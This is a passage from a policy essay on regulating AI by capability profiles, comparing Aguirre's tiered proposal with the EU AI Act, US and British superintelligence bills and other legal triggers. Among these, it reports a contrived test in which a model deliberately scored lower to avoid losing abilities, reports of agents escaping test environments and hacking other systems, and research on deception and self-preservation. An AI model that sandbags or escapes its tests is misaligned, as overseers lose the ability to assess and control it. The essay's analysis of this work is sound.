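| *M* | 2.4 | 4 |
| Spread, *S* | 0.89 | 2 |
| Generality, *Γ* | 1.12 | 0.5 |

System A is more than twice as general as B, because it fails mostly on hard questions while B fails half of even the easiest. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles about continuing a series of letters, and found two programs that resembled B. These two solved some difficult series but failed on simple ones that followed a different kind of pattern. They scored well on capability but lower than most of the people on generality.

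The formula is useful for regulation. If a system is highly general in this sense, a tester who sees it solve a hard problem can expect it to solve easier ones too. This is consistent with Aguirre's view that generality makes systems harder to predict, because he is referring to what a system will do rather than which tasks it can do.

However, the formula does not take subjects into account. A system that solved a random half of the questions in every subject would get the same score as B. A chess program that solved every problem up to some difficulty would count as perfectly general on a test of chess problems. So the formula measures how complete a system's ability is within a test, and whoever chooses the test decides how broad a system's ability must be to count as general.

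Verbal definitions leave the same choice open. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as general-purpose if it can solve chemical equations and write treatment plans, even if it knows only biology. Aguirre would probably call that model narrow. In 2025, Burden and colleagues proposed testing for core abilities instead, such as learning new concepts and reasoning with numbers. This seems more promising than counting subjects, but someone would still have to set the passing marks.

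### What "expert level" leaves open

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposes comparing AI with skilled adults. A system at the 50th percentile is "competent", one at the 90th is "expert" and one at the 99th is a "virtuoso". The paper rates performance separately from generality and treats autonomy as a matter of how people deploy a system.

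Percentiles work well for one skill with an agreed test, like Go. They are much less clear when a system's abilities are uneven. Suppose an expert scores 100 in each of ten fields, and a model scores 130 in six of them and 60 in the other four. The model's average is 102, so it passes if the law uses the average or requires expert level in most fields. If the law requires expert level in nine of the ten fields, the model falls three fields short.

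In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre accepts that there is no single human level, because people differ greatly and an AI system may be far better than them at some things and far worse at others, but he still thinks thresholds are needed. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. The humans might be graduates or specialists, for example, and might or might not have internet access.

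Aguilera Briones also used several kinds of definition to check the claim that AI systems are already generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a full range of mental abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not. Economic definitions were inconclusive without data on whether AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute, but the definitions clearly lead to different results.

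A law could specify the tasks, the comparison group and the time allowed. This would make the results consistent, but the law would be somewhat arbitrary and would go out of date as developers trained their models for the listed tasks.

### The same four systems, classified twice

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems in 2025 on scales from 0 to 5. The last column below applies Aguirre's definitions to the same systems, using his examples as a guide.

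| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Strong properties by Aguirre's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Intelligence, and arguably autonomy |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Generality |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Generality, and probably autonomy |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Autonomy and intelligence |

The classifications agree most on generality. If 3 or more counts as strong, the two language models are general and the other two systems are narrow, which matches Aguirre's view.

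They are harder to reconcile on autonomy. AlphaGo and Claude both score 3. If a law counted 3 as strong, AlphaGo would qualify, though it can only play Go. If the law required 4, only the car would qualify, although Claude could carry out long series of actions on a computer without direct supervision. Aguirre's wording also leaves AlphaGo's position unclear. AlphaGo played whole games unaided, and a game is certainly a many-step task, but whether it counts as "real-world relevant" is debatable.

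Even the individual ratings are debatable. AlphaGo's autonomy is rated 3, the level at which an agent needs a person's input on critical decisions, but it needed no such input during a game. People only started and ended its games and dealt with technical problems. Another rater could reasonably have given it a 4, the level for agents that do everything alone in limited circumstances.

Goal complexity is no substitute for intelligence. AlphaGo played better than any human but has the lowest score for goal complexity, because its only goal was to win at Go. ChatGPT-3.5 was not an expert at anything, but it scores higher because it could respond sensibly to complicated requests. A law based on intelligence would therefore be stricter with AlphaGo than with ChatGPT-3.5, while a law based on goal complexity would do the reverse.

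### Power to affect the world

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of an AI agent published since 1995 and identified four dimensions underlying them. They argue that each matters to a regulator for a different reason. Autonomy determines how much oversight an agent needs, and efficacy determines how much harm it could do. Goal complexity makes it harder to check that the agent is pursuing the right goals. Generality helps to show whether rules for one industry would be enough.

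Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change its surroundings and on what those surroundings are. In a "mediated" environment, the agent affects the world only through people.

| Influence on the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

This captures differences in access, which Aguirre's properties leave out. An inspector can also check much of it without testing the model, by listing the accounts, tools and machines the agent can reach.

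However, a trading program fits none of the matrix's columns. It acts on real markets without human help, so its environment is not simulated, mediated or physical. Knight's router would therefore be hard to place, despite the damage it did. A fourth column for direct action through computers would cover trading programs and most of today's agents. The matrix also leaves out a system's purpose, so it cannot distinguish a driverless car from a missile battery, which both act on the physical world.

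### A profile with eight abilities

In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues published a much more detailed attempt to measure profiles, *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They wanted to help employers decide which work to give to AI. They began with 18 mental abilities, including planning, working memory and understanding other people's emotions, and assembled 19,535 questions from 22 existing tests.

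Two language models then rated, from 0 to 5, how much of each ability each question required. Their ratings barely agreed for two abilities, so the researchers dropped those abilities. The remaining 16 often appeared together in difficult questions, so the researchers merged them into eight.

A system's margin on an ability is its level minus the level the question demands. The chance of a correct answer depends on all the relevant margins, so the researchers had to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose a system is 3 points above what a question demands in language and 3 points below in planning. If strengths fully make up for weaknesses, the margins cancel out and the system has a 50 per cent chance. Under the researchers' rule, which gives more weight to the weakest ability, the chance is about 9 per cent. They chose this rule because it worked best in simulations, but they have not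 yet shown that real tasks behave this way. Aguirre's argument depends on a similar choice between multiplying the three properties and adding them.

The researchers profiled six models from Google and OpenAI. All six had similar strengths and weaknesses, doing best on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and worst on planning, practical reasoning and keeping track of objects. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from the others mainly in planning and mental control. It scored 4.25 on planning, compared with 2.37 for the next best model.

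In a survey, 410 workers then rated how important each ability was for 18 kinds of work activity, such as solving problems and building rapport. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable model for all 18. But the workers did not rate how much of each ability the work required, so the scores can be used to rank the models, but not to tell whether any of them could do the work.

The researchers tested their method on 20 invented systems with known profiles. It recovered each system's relative strengths well, with a correlation of 0.92. For overall levels, the correlation was only 0.12 when the method estimated a separate baseline for each system, but 0.98 when all 20 shared one baseline. A legal threshold concerns the overall level, so a regulator would have to fix one baseline and use it for every later test.

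### Whether the properties move together

Driverless cars show that a narrow system can be high in both autonomy and intelligence, so the three properties don't always rise together. If they did, one score could replace a separate score for each, and almost no systems would be strong on only two. The properties are harder to separate in general models, where the same training tends to improve many abilities at once.

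Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that a single factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between language models' scores on standard benchmarks. That suggests that models good at one kind of question are usually good at others, but the result may also reflect the questions themselves. Prunty and colleagues merged abilities because hard questions tend to require several at once. A test made of such questions can't show whether a model could have one ability without the others.

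The correlation between capability and generality varies widely between tests. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.03 among 496 people solving mazes and 0.36 among 48 people solving letter puzzles. It was 0.92 for humans, monkeys and neural networks recognising objects, though much of that may be due to the narrow range of difficulty. Among 419 programs that classified flowers, it was negative under one measure of difficulty. High capability doesn't guarantee generality, so a regulator would have to measure both.

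Intelligence and autonomy are harder to separate in general models, at least when autonomy means the ability to work alone, because the planning and control that set Gemini 3.1 Pro apart also help an agent finish long tasks without help. Autonomy in the sense of permission is easier to separate from intelligence, because the operator decides what a model may do alone and can withhold permission even from a highly intelligent one.

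The overlap could lead to counting the same ability twice. Suppose one ability determines a model's scores for both autonomy and intelligence, and it rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The product of the two scores rises from 0.25 to 0.49, so the estimated risk nearly doubles although the ability grew by only 40 per cent.

### When test results mislead

A model may score lower on a test than it could. In 2024 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with documents stating that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Its accuracy fell from 99 to 34 per cent. The researchers had contrived this setting, but a law that imposed heavier duties on capable models would create a similar incentive in practice, and would give developers an even clearer reason to want low scores.

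Tests are better at showing that a system has a property than that it lacks one. If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used a poor scaffold, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. The case for treating two-property systems lightly, however, depends on showing that the third property is missing.

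In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to a loss of control, such as deception, self-preservation and situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. They rated how well each study measured what it set out to measure, how fully it covered the property and how far its results would apply outside the laboratory. No study did well on applicability outside the laboratory.

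Situational awareness was especially hard to judge. On balance, the evidence was against it, but the verdict ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible" depending on how strictly the reviewers scored the studies. A model that correctly describes itself may understand its situation or may have memorised a description from its training data. The review also covered only models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

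Better tests may not solve the whole problem. To show convincingly that a model can copy itself across the internet and survive, researchers would have to let it try, which would be irresponsible. Uuk and colleagues therefore expect evidence of the most dangerous abilities to stay limited, even if those abilities are real.

The review also assesses each property separately and does not model how the properties combine, which seriously limits its use in any argument about missing properties. Deception, for example, may matter far more in a model that can plan than in one that can't. Researchers could begin to study these interactions by running the same model with different tools and levels of supervision.

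### Which thing to measure

Some properties belong to a model and others to the product built around it. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found that most definitions leave the boundary between the two unclear. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On this definition, GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT and AutoGPT are systems.

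The boundary between a model and the product built on it has already mattered in legal disputes. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because parts of the app had led the model to produce that material. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, partly over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures for users, but these did not remove anything the model had learned.

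Generality comes mostly from the model, so its developer can test for it once, before release. Autonomy depends on the whole system. Intelligence depends partly on the model and partly on the rest of the system, since a good scaffold can raise a model's success rate. The developer of a downloadable model can't know what tools people will give it, and a small company that builds an agent may be unable to test how general the model is, so it is possible that no single company has all the information needed to complete a profile.

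The profile may also soon be out of date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that new tools, memory or many more users can change it even if the model stays the same. They recommend reassessing each deployment regularly, but leave open when a modified agent should count as a new one. Prunty and colleagues tested models without scaffolds, and point out that software that tracks objects could make up for one of the models' worst weaknesses. A company could quickly add such software after an assessment, which would make the profile inaccurate.

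### What an inspector could establish today

| Question | How to check | Reliability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve important actions? | Settings and logs that the operator can't alter | High |
| What can the system reach? | A list of its tools, accounts and machines | High |
| Is it a narrow system or a general model with a narrow job? | Training records and the name of the model | High for most products, lower for hybrids |
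| Can it finish long tasks alone? | Trials with a good scaffold | Good if it succeeds, poor if it fails |
| Is it at expert level across a broad range of tasks? | Comparisons with named groups of experts | Low near the threshold |
| Could someone easily make it autonomous? | Ask independent testers to try | Good if they succeed, poor if they fail |

Checks are most reliable when they examine how people built and connected a system, and least reliable when they try to find the limits of a general model's abilities. It is therefore fairly easy to establish how autonomous, general and intelligent a driverless car is, because it is designed for a narrow task and its safety record is public. This is much harder for an oracle, because its lack of autonomy depends on what anyone with access could connect it to.

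## What would a law based on the three properties require, and which laws come close?

Aguirre would require developers to register any AI system with two of the three properties before training it, and to get a safety case approved before anyone uses it. No country's law sorts AI systems this way. The European Union's AI Act comes closest because an annex lets regulators consider a general model's autonomy, adaptability and tools. Bills in the United States and Britain would ban "superintelligence", but their definitions leave out at least one of the three properties and could cover some oracles and trading programs.

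### Five tiers

| Tier | Which systems | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak on all three properties | None | None |
| 1 | Strong on one | None | Depend on risk and use, and may include an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong on two | Register with the developer's national authority | A safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, plus independent audits |
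| 3 | Strong on all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A stronger safety case that also covers cybersecurity, human control, a permanent off switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
| 4 | Above 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Illegal until countries agree to raise the limit | Illegal until countries agree to raise the limit |

Tier 2 audits would include attempts to make the system misbehave, some by testers who can examine its inner workings. Every country where people could use the system would have to approve the results, so a developer with customers in 30 countries might need 30 approvals unless the countries recognised each other's.

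Tier 3 would permit a system with all three properties if its developer could guarantee that the risk was low enough. Aguirre hopes that companies will not build such systems until they can make them controllable. Tier 4 is a backstop that applies whatever properties a system has, so even a passive oracle would be illegal if its training used too much computation. A computing cluster running at the speed limit would reach the training limit in about four months. Aguirre counts all the computation behind a model, including the training of any larger model whose answers it learned from, so a developer could not avoid the limit through distillation.

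Registration before training would require developers to predict how autonomous, general and intelligent a system will be. That is easy for a company training a program to drive, but the developer of a general model may not know until training is over whether the model reaches expert level. The authority would have to rely on forecasts or on the planned amount of computation.

The tiers can also impose heavier duties on a system because it works well. A driverless car that drives worse than an expert has only one strong property, autonomy, and belongs in tier 1. If an update makes it as good as an expert, it moves to tier 2, although it is now less likely to crash. Regulators could correct for this by using their discretion in tier 1 to demand a safety case from the worse car too.

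### Who pays for the harm

Licensing would take years to set up, so Aguirre wants legislators to change liability law first. Under ordinary fault-based rules, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to show that a particular company was careless. For systems with all three properties, he proposes strict liability, under which the companies must pay for harm even if they were careful. US courts already apply this standard to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as transporting explosives.

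Suppose a company could spend $2 million on a safety measure that would remove a 1 per cent chance of $1 billion in damage, preventing $10 million of harm on average. If victims could prove fault only one time in ten, the measure would save the company an average of $1 million in compensation, so the company would lose money by adopting it. If the company always had to pay for the harm, the measure would save it an average of $8 million more than it cost.

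The liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. If a start-up with $1 million built an agent on a large company's model and the agent did $10 million of damage, the victim could claim all of it from the model's developer. The developer could then pursue the start-up for its share. Users would not be liable under these rules, but executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

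No company can pay out more than it owns, so even strict liability gives it too little reason to prevent a very large disaster. Aguirre accepts this and expects licensing to address that risk instead. He also wants judges to be able to halt clearly dangerous training or use before it causes harm.

A developer could return to fault-based liability through any one of five safe harbours:

- The system is weak, meaning below human expert level at its intended tasks.
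- It is narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks that its developer designed and trained it for.
- It is passive, meaning that it can do little without direct human control, even after modest changes.
- It is small, with no more than a tenth of the computation allowed by the tier 4 limits.
- There is a guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

A developer would need a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor to use most of these systems. For a small system, credible estimates of its computation would be enough.

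The definition of "weak" has a loophole. Aguirre judges a system by the tasks it does best in the tier table, but by the tasks it is meant for when he defines "weak". A company could therefore sell a highly capable agent for a job it does badly and claim the safe harbour. Judging systems by the tasks they do best in both places would prevent this.

The safe harbour for small systems may be a bigger gap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some of the most advanced, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Aguirre's wording would let regulators set the threshold as high as 10²⁶. An agent with all three properties might then avoid strict liability because its developer had trained it efficiently.

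### Two answers about driverless cars

Aguirre is inconsistent about driverless cars. In the body of his essay, he writes that a narrow autonomous system such as a driverless car would remain under the "significant regulation it already is" and would not face enhanced liability. But a car that matches expert drivers is strong on autonomy and intelligence, which puts it in tier 2. Its maker would have to register it before training and get a safety case and audits approved before putting it on the road. This would be a large change, because US carmakers now certify for themselves that new cars meet federal safety standards.

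The essay's remark may apply only until licensing begins, since Aguirre expects the safe harbours to become "relatively lighter regulatory regimes" later. Tier 2 is lighter than tier 3 but still heavier than the current federal rules for cars. A simple solution would be to accept approval from an industry's own regulator in place of tier 2 approval. This would also suit trading programs, which European firms must already test before use.

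### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates most AI systems according to their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and classes some other uses as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, is also high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

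Autonomy is part of the Act's definition of an AI system, but it doesn't make a system high-risk. It matters more in an exemption that frees a system with a listed use from the high-risk duties if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, or if it prepares or checks a person's work without replacing that person's judgement. A program that files job applications by date would probably qualify, but one that ranks applicants would not. The exemption works much like Aguirre's safe harbours for narrow and passive systems, except that it never applies to systems that profile people.

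The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. During 2026, the European Parliament and the EU's national governments backed delaying them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into products.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and their competence at a wide range of tasks. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, but can argue that the model is an exception.

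The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output
- test results, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it can use
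- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses use it
- the number of registered end users

The criterion on test results includes generality and autonomy, and the comparison with the most advanced models measures intelligence. A model's tools correspond roughly to efficacy, the dimension that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel added. But the annex doesn't set a minimum for any criterion or specify how to combine them, so a model that lacks autonomy is not automatically exempt. Comparing models with each other also avoids having to define human expert level. However, the standard rises as the best models improve, so a model could fall below it without becoming any safer.

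Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the Commission's guidelines, another company that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third as much computation as the original training. Putting a model in a loop with tools requires no training, so someone who turns an oracle into an agent this way would not take on these duties.

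The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

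Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. That reading fits Aguirre's main criticism, that the Act restricts what companies deploy in Europe but does not stop them from developing AGI. He also objects that it exempts military AI and is hard to enforce against American companies. His tiers would apply before training, so they would leave less doubt about systems still in testing.

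### The US bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, give two tests for superintelligence. A system that met either one would be illegal:

- It can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so.
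- It can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The first test closely resembles Aguirre's definition of strong intelligence in a general system. It requires generality and intelligence but not autonomy, so it would ban an oracle that Aguirre would allow with a safety case. The second test does require an ability to act.

The sponsors have also described the ban more narrowly. A 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", which would exclude a system that only equalled people. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI that people can no longer control or turn off, which would exclude any oracle that stayed under control, however intelligent.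 Of the three descriptions, Casar's fits the sponsors' stated worry best, but the summary's would be easier to test safely.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, much as in Aguirre's tier 3. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

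The fiercest dispute is over a further ban, on systems with "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions. Del Schlangen points out in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits.

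Schlangen argues that this would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors' announcement of the bill said current models can hack into computers, which is another listed trait, and "automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen also cites a November 2026 METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but a model that automates research would have the trait however much it speeds research up. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

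The sponsors regard the abilities of current models as a reason for the bill. Sanders argues that if AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and that companies in no other industry set safety rules according to their own tolerance for risk. In these replies, neither man disputes Schlangen's reading of the text. According to the summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect companies to modify existing models rather than destroy them. That would be difficult, because unlearning methods often hide an ability without removing it.

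Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that some employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a shorter bill that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. Schlangen notes that the current bill uses that term once, without defining it.

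An earlier bill, U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, has a definition closer to Aguirre's. It defines superintelligence partly by long-term autonomous operation and superhuman performance across different kinds of cognitive task, according to a summary by CongressDocket. But the bill's main duties would depend on training compute rather than on a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a federal testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The definition would mainly guide what the testers looked for and reported to Congress.

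### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the campaign group drafted the bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

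Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes almost the same definition from the bill as introduced. The definition mentions neither human-level performance nor breadth. Sobel has also proposed an amendment to give Britain an AI "kill switch". Its definition of superintelligence, quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape oversight and upset international stability. This adds autonomy but still includes no test of generality.

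The draft bill also restricts four "precursor skills": cyberattack, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring financial resources, and developing dangerous technology. A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently". It still counts as independent if a person's involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or if the person only carries out the system's directions. An oracle could therefore meet the test if its users did whatever it recommended. This makes the test better than Aguirre's definition of a passive system at identifying the loss of control that could happen when people hand over their decisions to AI.

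Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills by accident, for instance by filtering training data. Improving them on purpose would be a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment. Good intentions would be no defence, so a security company could break the law by training an AI system to find weaknesses in its clients' networks.

Like the US bill, the draft would ban some automated AI research, but laboratories could keep using AI in research with human approval. The ban covers work in which an AI system determines or materially influences the goals or methods, unless a person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

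The bill has little chance of becoming law. The government opposed it despite support from more than 70 MPs and peers, according to Stan (2026) in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. But the government was exploring narrower measures against national security threats, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

### How each text would treat two-property systems

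| Text | Narrow autonomous system | Oracle | Weak general agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's proposal | Tier 2, with fault-based liability | The same if it is hard to make autonomous, otherwise tier 3 and strict liability | Tier 2, with fault-based liability |
| EU AI Act | Depends on its use | Extra duties if its model is among the most advanced | High-risk duties if it does a listed job, but rarely extra duties for its model |
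| US ban | Legal unless it has a precursor trait | Illegal if it matches people across a broad range of tasks | Legal unless it has a precursor trait |
| Hawley's bill | Testing only if training used more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same |
| British draft | Legal unless it threatens national security, but with limits on precursor skills | The same, with the limits applying if it directs people's actions | The same, though few would have the skills |

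The AI Act's high-risk duties would not cover most of the narrow systems that have caused trouble so far. Share trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though other European rules control trading programs, and driverless cars remain under separate EU vehicle rules. The Act also exempts military AI, so it would not fill the gap in controls on weapons.

The precursor traits in the US bill could apply to systems far from superintelligence. A poker program that bluffs is deceiving humans, and a weak agent that reports success after failing arguably is too. A court might read the deception trait more narrowly, since a precursor must be something that could lead to superintelligence. But developers who guessed wrong would face prison, so many would probably want a clearer definition before taking that risk.

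The British draft could cover narrow systems for a different reason. A swarm of autonomous drones that could defeat the British army might count as superintelligence even if it could do nothing else. The prohibition would bind the Crown, so it could restrict any of the army's own weapons that would be dangerous enough if turned against Britain.

A trading agent that learns from experience and controls enough money to buy services also seems to fit the draft's description of acquiring financial resources. Knight Capital's router would not be covered, because the draft applies only to systems that adapt in ways their developers did not fully specify. But a London fund that trained a more profitable learning agent could be committing a crime, unless a court decided that skill at trading was not a sign that the agent was approaching superintelligence.

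## Would rules based on capability profiles work better than the alternatives?

Capability profiles would probably work better as one legal trigger among several than as the only one. A trigger is the fact that brings a system or a company under a law. The three main alternatives are what people use a system for, how much computation its training took, and how much its developer spends on AI. Profile rules give developers a reason to leave out a dangerous property, which these alternatives mostly do not. But profile rules would treat a program that designs virus genomes more lightly than a driverless car.

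### The case for each trigger

Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and plans to build a model that answers scientists' questions at expert level in most fields. Training will take 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which about 15,000 modern chips could do in 100 days. The company could sell the model as a website that only answers questions, or connect it to laboratory equipment and let it run experiments on its own.

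Aguirre favours profiles because they would steer that choice. The company would face fault-based liability for the website, if customers could not easily make the model autonomous, but strict liability for the laboratory agent, which would also need a much stronger safety case. If autonomy would earn the company an extra $50 million a year and the heavier rules would cost it $80 million, it would build the website. Aguirre holds that good regulation changes the direction of innovation rather than its amount. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that identical standards for very different agents would burden some needlessly and leave dangerous gaps in the rules for others.

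The rules won't steer developers away from autonomy if it is worth more to them than the cost of complying. If autonomy were worth $200 million a year to the company, it would build the agent and pay that cost. Developers have rushed to build agents since 2025, which suggests that autonomy is often worth a great deal.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for regulating how AI is used. They argue that harm depends on context, which a model usually lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter or a bank may have it. For the science model, the chemical supplier and the laboratory's safety officer might be best placed to prevent harm, and neither would need to know how intelligent the model is. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption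 to be slow where mistakes have serious consequences, which would give regulators time. That seems right for hospitals, but OpenClaw reached thousands of computers within days.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan object that users can do little about dangers that arise in training. If a model might deceive or blackmail its users, they point out, it makes little sense to put the users in charge of preventing it. Rules on how AI is used can also apply very widely. A Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025 would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

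An advantage of rules based on computation is that a company can estimate the amount before training starts. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the standard argument that, for a given type of model, more training computation strongly predicts greater capability, that regulators can measure and verify computation fairly easily, and that a high threshold spares small developers. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler took a similar view in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but recommended computation only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The science model would cross the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but not California's 10²⁶.

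Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead. In their example, a law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced general AI, and would apply to everything risky that the company does. The law would cover the science company whichever product it chose. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, whereas a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

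Regulating the company rather than its models covers dangers that no rule about models would address, such as a foreign government stealing the company's training methods or an employee sabotaging its security. It also avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, however it divided its work into models.

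But a spending trigger still requires some definition of capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers only research that aims at a model able to "perform a wide range of intellectual tasks" and reason about as well as a typical person. This is a test of the generality and intelligence the developer is aiming for, which is easier to apply than a test of the finished model because a company has to tell its investors what it is trying to build.

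The dollar figure would also become outdated. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. At the 2026 rate, the company spends $1 billion about every nine days, although some of that pays for serving customers. In 2023 the trigger might have missed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do, but the companies' spending has changed very fast.

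### Five systems under four regimes

The table assumes a particular version of each regime. The profile rules are Aguirre's tiers. The use rules are existing industry regulations plus a list of high-risk uses like the one in the EU's AI Act. The compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the developer threshold is $1 billion a year. An asterisk marks an entry that depends on judgement.

| System | Profile | Use | Compute | Developer |
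|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent that learns, built by a medium-sized fund | Covers it, but not its interactions with other firms' agents* | Covers runaway orders, but not learned collusion | Misses it | Misses it |
| Driverless car that matches expert drivers | Covers it, but partly repeats vehicle regulators' work* | Covers it through permits and recalls | Probably misses it* | Misses a company that only makes cars, but may cover one owned by an AI developer* |
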